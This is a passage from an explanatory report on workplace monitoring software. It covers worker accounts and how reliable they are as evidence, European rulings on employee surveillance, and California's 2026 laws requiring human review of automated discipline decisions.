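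An employer can also contest an unemployment claim by arguing that it dismissed the worker for misconduct, and a monitoring log would be useful evidence. Besse's case comes closest to documenting this, though it concerned severance rather than unemployment benefits. She sought $4,166.67 and lost because the tribunal found, partly because of the tracking record, that the firm had just cause to dismiss her.

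### Pressure without a dismissal letter

Many people who suffer under monitoring never receive a formal penalty, so counts of dismissals leave them out. Luis, a former Amazon warehouse worker quoted by UC Riverside researchers, said he quit because he could not bear being treated "like a robot". He felt he had to work without pausing and could not stop to ask a colleague for help with a heavy item. He also described physical pain and depression.

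Workers can also face pressure from targets that nobody has explained to them. UC Riverside reports that in 2024 California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for more than 59,000 violations of the state's warehouse quota law, which requires employers to tell workers their quotas. A regulator's penalty is stronger evidence than one worker's account, but this one concerned two warehouses and doesn't show how many people Amazon disciplined for missing a quota.

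Lannie Duong, the pharmacist whose employer timed her calls and appointments, told the Associated Press how her job ended. ABC News quotes her as saying she felt "not trusted, not appreciated, almost completely hopeless". She went on medical leave and began volunteering with other pharmacists to organise a union. She says her employment ended after the leave. Her account alone doesn't establish whether the reason was the length of her appointments, her leave, her organising or something else.

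Business Insider reported in 2025 that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had pressed employees who were training its chatbot, Grok, to install the monitoring software Hubstaff on their personal laptops. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told the Associated Press that people should expect some monitoring on a machine their employer has issued. On a personal laptop, though, a screenshot could show the owner's bank balance or a message from her doctor. The report of pressure at xAI is not evidence that anyone lost a job for refusing to install the software.

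Software can also prevent workers from using their own judgment to do the job better. Tung and colleagues describe a hotel housekeeper with 11 rooms to clean, five on one floor and six on another. The program sent her back and forth between the floors four times and made her switch wings three more times, though she could have finished one floor before starting the other. She had to follow the route or face discipline. A supervisor who saw only that she was slow might blame her for delays the route caused.

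### Organising under observation

Monitoring can interfere with union organising. An employer may use it to find out who supports a union and punish them. Workers may also keep quiet because they think their employer could find out, even if no manager ever looks at the data.

Wendy Taylor, who works at an Amazon warehouse in Missouri, told The Guardian that managers could see on their laptops when a worker was inactive, and that this made it uncomfortable to talk to colleagues about safety or quotas, according to Tung and colleagues. She and several co-workers filed a charge of unfair labour practices against the company. Her account is good evidence of how the monitoring felt to her, but the charge is an allegation.

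A tracker that flags inactivity could discourage organising even if the company installed it only to speed up work. It would flag two workers who stopped for ten minutes to discuss a petition, just as it would if they were discussing football. An employer that wanted to avoid this effect could leave short gaps out of its records, but it would then know less about the pace of work.

Tung and colleagues also say that Google developed a browser extension to alert managers to internal meetings of 100 or more employees, "partially to weed out employee organizing". The tool's existence would not prove this accusation about its purpose, because a company might also want to stop people from filling hundreds of calendars by mistake. Internal documents about why Google built it, or cases in which a manager acted on an alert, would be much better evidence.

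The same caution applies to another of their examples, an AI service that analyses employees' emails and chats for sentiment and flags objectionable topics. They say Walmart, Starbucks, Delta Air Lines and T-Mobile have begun to use it. Such a service could spot a union drive early, and a company fighting a union would have a reason to use it that way. But the fact that these companies use the service doesn't show that they have used it to look for union drives.

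Tung and colleagues say that Amazon uses its technology to control the routes and delivery order of drivers who work for its contractors, but denies being their joint employer. They report that when drivers at one contractor unionised, Amazon announced that it would end the contract, which in effect put the drivers out of work. If that account is right, Amazon's power over the drivers came mainly from being able to drop the contractor, and the monitoring mattered because it let Amazon direct their work without hiring them.

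Retaliation is hard to prove when every worker has a long record of small lapses. Suppose 30 of a warehouse's 200 workers had a similar number of idle alerts last month, and the company dismissed only the one who had been collecting signatures for a union. The alerts look like a legitimate reason until someone compares her record with those of the other 29. Only the company has the monitoring data needed for that comparison, but if she could get access to it, it would be her best evidence.

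### Twenty-five workers in California

In October 2026 a coalition of research and labour organisations published *Bossware Comes to California*, which draws on the experience of 25 workers in the state. Lansing (2026), in *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, says they worked in industries including health care, warehousing, software engineering, cleaning and hospitality. Víctor Sánchez, who directs the Los Angeles Alliance for a New Economy, a member of the coalition, told Lansing that some workers had lost their jobs and had no way to challenge the decision because nobody would tell them whom to speak to.

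The coalition wants regulation that gives workers the right to appeal decisions and to see and correct their data, and Sánchez's group is helping to draft local rules. California has already passed laws on AI at work, which KQED's *California’s New AI ‘Bossware’ Laws Are About to Take Effect* (2026) covers. A group that campaigns for such laws has a reason to choose the most troubling stories. It may also hear stories that official surveys miss, since a hotel cleaner who fears for her job is more likely to talk to an organiser she trusts than to a stranger on the phone.

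Interviews like these are most useful for learning how a harm happens. One worker can explain that the software locked her out, that her supervisor said he could not overrule it, and that human resources never replied. If her messages confirm this, her case shows that it can happen. Workers are less reliable sources on their employers' motives. Sánchez thinks the tools are meant to make jobs less skilled and move towards a "workerless future", but interviews with workers cannot establish that.

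The 25 interviews also can't show how common a practice is, though Lansing concludes from the report that bossware is widespread across industries. Even if the coalition had picked the workers at random and none of them had lost pay because of a tracking error, as many as 11 percent of workers in the state could still have lost pay that way.

Court records have a different bias, because people sue when they have enough to gain. If one company wrongly docks 1,000 workers $30 each, and another wrongly dismisses ten people who each lose $30,000, a lawyer will probably take only the dismissal cases. The court files will then contain several wrongful dismissal cases and nothing about the docked pay, which affected a hundred times as many people. If the dismissed workers settle, as Kraemer may have done, the files won't contain a ruling on whether the dismissals were wrongful.

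People file lawsuits and call reporters when monitoring goes wrong, so published cases are also weak evidence of what share of employers use it fairly. Measuring how often workers lose pay would require payroll data from a random sample of companies that dock pay, including how many hours each company left unpaid and how many of those hours were later shown to be work.

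## What courts and regulators have decided

Researchers can rarely inspect an employer's monitoring system, but regulators and courts can make a company hand over its settings, logs and internal rules. Their rulings are therefore good evidence of what a particular employer recorded and how it used the record. They can't show how common the practice is, and a court's decision on whether monitoring was lawful doesn't establish whether it harmed anyone.

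### Necessity and proportionality

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer in the EU needs a legal ground for collecting data about its staff. Employers who monitor usually rely on their "legitimate interests". A company that wants to know what hours its remote staff work has a genuine and lawful purpose, but the monitoring must also be necessary for that purpose, so the company may not take screenshots if login and logout times would do. Even necessary monitoring must be proportionate, meaning the company's interest must outweigh the intrusion on its staff.

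A separate GDPR rule, data minimisation, limits how much data an employer collects. An employer with good reason to record something can still break this rule by keeping too much detail.

### Idle minutes and screenshots

The ruling closest to ordinary office software comes from CNIL, the French data protection authority, which fined a real estate company €40,000 on 19 December 2024 (Lewis Silkin, *Real estate company fined for excessive surveillance*, 2025). The company's software treated employees as inactive if they did not touch the keyboard or mouse for a set period of 3 to 15 minutes. It also logged websites and programs and took regular screenshots, according to PILA's *French supervisory body fines real estate company for excessive employee monitoring* (2025). The legal news site Mondaq reports that inactivity could lead to salary deductions.

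The company wanted to track the working time and productivity of remote staff. CNIL found that the software could not measure working time reliably, because people also work in meetings and on the phone. Vendors admit this on their help pages, but in this case it meant that the employer had no lawful basis for the measurement. CNIL also objected that screenshots could capture private messages and passwords. According to Botchorichvili's *France*, CNIL's position is that remote work cannot justify permanent surveillance.

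The company also had two cameras continuously recording images and sound in work and break areas. It said they were there to prevent theft, but that does little to explain why it needed to record conversations during breaks.

In its defence, the company said the measures had lasted only 11 weeks and that it had told staff about the software orally, according to HR Policy Global's *GDPR*. The 11-week claim is hard to reconcile with Arthur Cox's *Employee monitoring at work*, which reports that CNIL found the software in use from September 2021 to October 2022. Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines, lists breaches of six articles, including those on informing staff, securing data and assessing risks in advance.

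Other French employers probably run similar software without ever being inspected. CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) reports 83 sanctions in 2025 and lists employee monitoring among their main subjects. Even if all 83 had concerned monitoring, any one company would have had very little chance of being sanctioned.

### Amazon's scanners

In its French warehouses, Amazon used data from workers' handheld scanners to calculate indicators of quality, productivity and inactivity. France's data protection authority, CNIL, fined the company €32 million in December 2023, according to CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024). Amazon argued that it needed the indicators to manage orders, maintain quality and safety, and help or reassign workers. CNIL accepted those aims but ruled three of the indicators unlawful.

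Amazon appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which disagreed about all three on 23 December 2025. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* gives the court's reasons:

| Indicator | What it flagged | CNIL's objection | Why the court allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun" | An item stored less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one | It timed every act of storage to the second | It looked for handling errors and set no pace |
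| "Idle time" | Ten minutes or more without a scan | Workers might have to justify any pause | It ignored shorter pauses and did not govern legal breaks |
| "Latency" | Gaps of one to ten minutes | Workers might have to justify even short pauses | It covered only the time just before and after scheduled breaks |

The court held that the indicators went no further than Amazon's legitimate interests required and did not excessively harm workers' privacy, health or safety, according to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1/2026* (2026), a digest of national court decisions of interest to the EU. The court did uphold the objection to storage, because Amazon had kept every indicator for 31 days for several purposes and could not show why each purpose needed all of them for that long. It cut the fine to €15 million.

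CNIL had suggested a less intrusive alternative in which supervisors would use live data to see who needed help and weekly totals to assess or train people. Amazon could still judge a worker's output, but a manager could no longer search a month of records of individual gaps in her work for a reason to criticise her.

This ruling doesn't establish that it is always fair for an office employer to record ten idle minutes. The court was considering workers whose tasks normally produce a steady run of scans. A gap in the scans usually means something has interrupted the task, though the worker may not be to blame. A lawyer who stops typing, however, may be reading a contract. The two French rulings are therefore compatible, because the case for an indicator depends on how closely it tracks the work.

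CNIL said the scanners put workers under continuous pressure, and the court did not find the effect of the monitoring excessive. Neither measured that effect or compared the workers' stress with that of unmonitored workers.

### A keylogger and a private chat

Germany's Federal Labour Court decided a case about full keystroke logging in July 2017. A company had told its staff that it would log internet traffic and the use of its systems. It then put software on a web developer's work computer that recorded everything he typed and took regular screenshots. When his managers confronted him, he admitted programming a computer game and doing some work for his father's business, but said he had done so mostly during breaks. The company dismissed him, arguing that the log showed he had spent substantial working time on private matters.

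The court refused to let the company use the log. It held that an employer may monitor someone this closely only if it already has a concrete suspicion of a crime or another serious breach of duty, and this employer had none. Without the log, the company had only the developer's own admissions, and the court considered that these called for a warning before any dismissal.

In Karlee Besse's case in Canada, by contrast, the tribunal relied on the tracking record, though her employer had used a less intrusive program. The German court's approach gives employers a reason to limit monitoring from the start, because a court may disregard a log they had no right to collect. It can also protect an employee who did spend working hours on a game.

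The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided Bărbulescu v. Romania, a case about private messages, in September 2017. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. The company, which banned personal use of its computers, recorded his messages for about a week, confronted him with a 45-page transcript that included intimate exchanges with his brother and his fiancée, and dismissed him.

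Romania's courts accepted that a company was entitled to check whether an employee was following its rules. By 11 votes to 6, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found that those courts had failed to protect his right to private life. They had not established whether the company had warned him in advance that it might read the content of his messages, or whether it could have enforced its ban on personal use of work computers without reading them. Nor had they identified a specific reason for such close monitoring. The company's worries about damage to its systems or leaks of trade secrets were theoretical, because nobody suspected him of either.

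The judgment set out what national courts should examine when an employer monitors messages, including prior notice, how much the employer read, its reasons, the available alternatives, the consequences for the worker and any safeguards against abuse. It did not forbid such monitoring, but a ban on personal messages was not enough to decide the matter for the employer.

### Why consent counts for little

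Under the GDPR, an employee's consent to monitoring is valid only if the employee gives it freely and can withdraw it without suffering for it. European data protection authorities doubt that employees can usually give such consent, because employees depend on their employer for their income.

In the German case, the employer gave employees a week to object to the logging. The developer stayed silent, and the court did not treat his silence as consent.

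Workers' consent can be valid when they face no penalty for refusing. For example, a company might offer staff a private tool that reminds them to take breaks and never shows managers who has switched it on, so a worker who declines it has little to fear. An employer that makes the software a condition of the job has to justify it some other way, usually by showing that it is necessary and proportionate.

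### What newer EU laws add

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it doesn't apply to a program that detects anger in the wording of an email, although the GDPR still does. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

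The Act also classifies AI that evaluates workers, or helps decide on their promotion or dismissal, as high-risk. Employers will have to assign competent people to oversee these systems, keep the systems' logs for at least six months and inform workers before using them. The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

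Even then, the Act may not cover simple scores, because its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Crossover's Intensity Score is a fixed formula, so the Act probably doesn't cover it, though it probably does cover a model that tags timecards with what the worker was doing. The cruder method could therefore be subject to fewer duties, even though it may judge people less accurately.

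The Platform Work Directive has stronger rules for people who get work through apps. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive forbids platforms to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, or to collect data while workers are not working or offering to work. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. The platform must give written reasons for that decision and for any refusal to pay for completed work. Workers can ask for a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks.

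This directive deals directly with withheld pay, but an accountant whose ordinary employer docks her pay for idle minutes can't use it. She has to rely on the GDPR and national employment law instead.

### The weak American baseline

The United States has no general federal law on workplace monitoring. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts the interception of messages, but its exceptions for consent and business use let employers monitor most of what happens on their own systems. A worker may give sufficient consent by accepting a monitoring policy on her first day. Federal labour law forbids employers from spying on union organising.

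Some states, including New York, Connecticut and Delaware, require employers to notify workers of electronic monitoring. Since 2022, New York employers have had to tell new staff in writing, obtain an acknowledgement and post the notice where workers can see it. New York's maximum penalty is $500 for a first offence, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one.

A New York employer can meet the state's notice requirement with a general warning that it may monitor email, telephone and internet use at any time. It doesn't have to disclose that it computes a productivity score, what applications lower the score, or whether managers use it to set raises. The requirement makes hidden monitoring riskier for employers but gives workers little help in challenging a score.

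### California's four laws

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed four laws that go further. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored or co-sponsored all four, called them the first of their kind in the country.

SB 947, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), matters most for productivity scores. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely on it primarily, a human must corroborate the decision. The employer must then tell the employee in writing that it relied on the system and whom to contact. If the employee asks, the employer must also give her a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used. The employer may not use the system's output for the decision if the reviewer cannot corroborate it or finds it inaccurate,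 incomplete or misleading.

The law covers processes based on data analytics as well as AI, and it explicitly mentions scores, so it probably covers most productivity scores. An employer might argue, though, that a formula as simple as Crossover's is only a "calculator", which the law exempts. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) advises employers to include productivity monitoring software when they list the tools affected.

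The other three laws are narrower. None of them sets a start date, so under California's usual rule they take effect on 1 January 2027.

According to GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), employers may not use AI surveillance tools to infer employees' emotional states or to collect neural data, meaning measurements of the nervous system. The ban may cover AI that looks for anger in emails because, unlike the EU's ban, it isn't limited to biometric data. Employers may still count keystrokes. The law also allows surveillance tools used "to ensure safety", but it is unclear whether these tools may infer emotion. An earlier version described in a California State Assembly analysis would also have restricted facial recognition and banned inferences from the way people walk.

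The third law bans monitoring employees in workplace bathrooms, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026). Employees may usually leave their monitoring devices outside, but the employer may still check when they go in and come out. A call-centre worker can therefore still have to explain how long she was in the bathroom. The version in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331* analysis would also have protected break rooms, locker rooms, lactation spaces and cafeterias, and stopped employers from recording how often workers used them.

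California employers already have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff at sites with 75 or more staff. SB 951, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), requires the notice to include the number of jobs being cut because of AI or other automation, the tasks the technology will take over and the kind of technology it is. The law firm Ogletree says the bill as first proposed would have required 90 days' notice when as few as 25 workers were affected. Claims handlers would learn from the notice that a system is replacing them, but their employer wouldn't have to disclose whether it had trained the system on records of their work.

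### The veto and the objections

SB 947 is the second attempt at such a law. Newsom vetoed its predecessor, SB 7, in October 2025, and LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025) records that the veto stood. SB 7 would also have required employers to notify workers before using an automated system. In his veto message, Newsom objected that this requirement would apply even to businesses using the most innocuous tools. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups had complained that the bill was too broad and would be costly to follow.

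The objection about breadth had merit. "Data analytics" that produces a score could describe a sales ranking in a spreadsheet, and workers who receive a notice about every such tool may stop reading the notices. SB 947 addresses this by requiring notice only after an employer has relied primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss someone, so workers may not learn about a score until it has counted against them.

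Legislators weakened the new bill as well. According to successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), earlier versions let workers sue for damages and obtain a copy of the last 12 months of data behind the decision. Later versions removed the right to sue for damages and replaced the copy with a description. Legislators also removed the private right to sue from AB 1883, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, which lists the association as opposing that bill through a coalition.

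### What a human reviewer can catch

Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) presents human oversight under SB 947 as a way to prevent abuses. How much it prevents will depend on the evidence the reviewer examines. The law lets the reviewer corroborate the decision with other evidence "or" with the data that produced the score. CDF Labor Law tells employers that the reviewer will need to look at supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, finished work and witness interviews, which is good advice but more than the law requires.

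An editor might receive a 20 percent activity rate because she marks up manuscripts on paper. A reviewer who opens the keystroke log will find long gaps that match the score exactly, which confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show whether she was working. He could see the mistake in a few minutes by looking at the edited manuscripts. He could arguably call the output "misleading" after reading only the log, but he would have to suspect a problem first.

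Courts can also examine whether staff really reviewed a decision. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on cases in which Uber had shut drivers out of its app over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found no proof that their role was much more than symbolic. SB 947 helps investigators check this, because once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to discipline an employee, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system.

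The employee can't bring that case herself under SB 947. The state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor has to bring it. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, while a four-hour review by someone paid $50 an hour costs $200. An employer comparing only these two sums would save money by skipping the review if it expected to be caught less than 40% of the time. But courts can also award punitive damages, and CDF Labor Law mentions reinstatement as a remedy, so a single case could cost far more than the penalty.

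### Which harms the rules reach

Several common uses of a score fall outside SB 947, or only partly inside it. The law doesn't define "disciplinary", so some of these answers will depend on how the Labor Commissioner and the courts read it:

| What the employer does | How SB 947 applies |
|---|---|
| Lets software dismiss someone | Forbidden |
| Dismisses someone mainly because of a low score | Allowed after human corroboration, with notice |
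| Treats the score as one minor reason among several | No review or notice required |
| Refuses a bonus or gives a smaller raise | Probably no review or notice, unless it is a punishment |
| Leaves working time unpaid because the software recorded it as idle | Forbidden if it breaks wage law |
| Ranks staff by activity every week | No review or notice required |
| Ends a contractor's contract over a score | Not covered, unless the contractor is legally an employee |

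The law does not restrict scoring itself, and it applies to score-based pay mainly when the employer was already breaking another law. Workers may have more protection when they receive a written warning that does not reduce their pay than when they lose a score-based bonus, which can be worth thousands of dollars.

The California privacy regulator's separate rules on automated decisions, which SB 947 leaves in force, partly fill this gap. They cover pay and bonuses, and larger businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. But they apply only when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. A manager's decision about a worker's bonus falls outside them if the manager understands the score, considers other information and has the authority to depart from the score.

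Workers may also struggle to use the rules against bias. SB 947 bars employers from inferring protected characteristics, such as disability, and CDF Labor Law notes that separate state rules against discrimination by automated systems took effect in October 2025. An employee who dictates her emails might learn from a description of her data that the software recorded almost no typing. But to show that the software marks down a whole group, she would need to compare that group's scores and finished work with other people's, and SB 947 gives her access only to her own data.

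None of the four laws limits the pace an employer may demand, so they do little for workers' autonomy. They do somewhat more to protect workers against managerial power. SB 947 forbids employers to punish workers because an automated system predicts they will exercise their legal rights, which would cover a program that singled out likely union supporters. It also lets cities and counties adopt stricter rules.

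The European test can stop monitoring earlier, because an employer has to justify collecting the data even if no one has yet lost a job or a bonus. A Californian bill, AB 1221, would have brought the state closer to this approach by requiring employers to explain in writing what each surveillance tool collected and why the monitoring was necessary, according to the bill tracker Legiplex. It would also have restricted the transfer of workers' data to outside companies, which the four new laws do not do. LegiScan's *CA AB1221* records that the bill failed on 2 February 2026.
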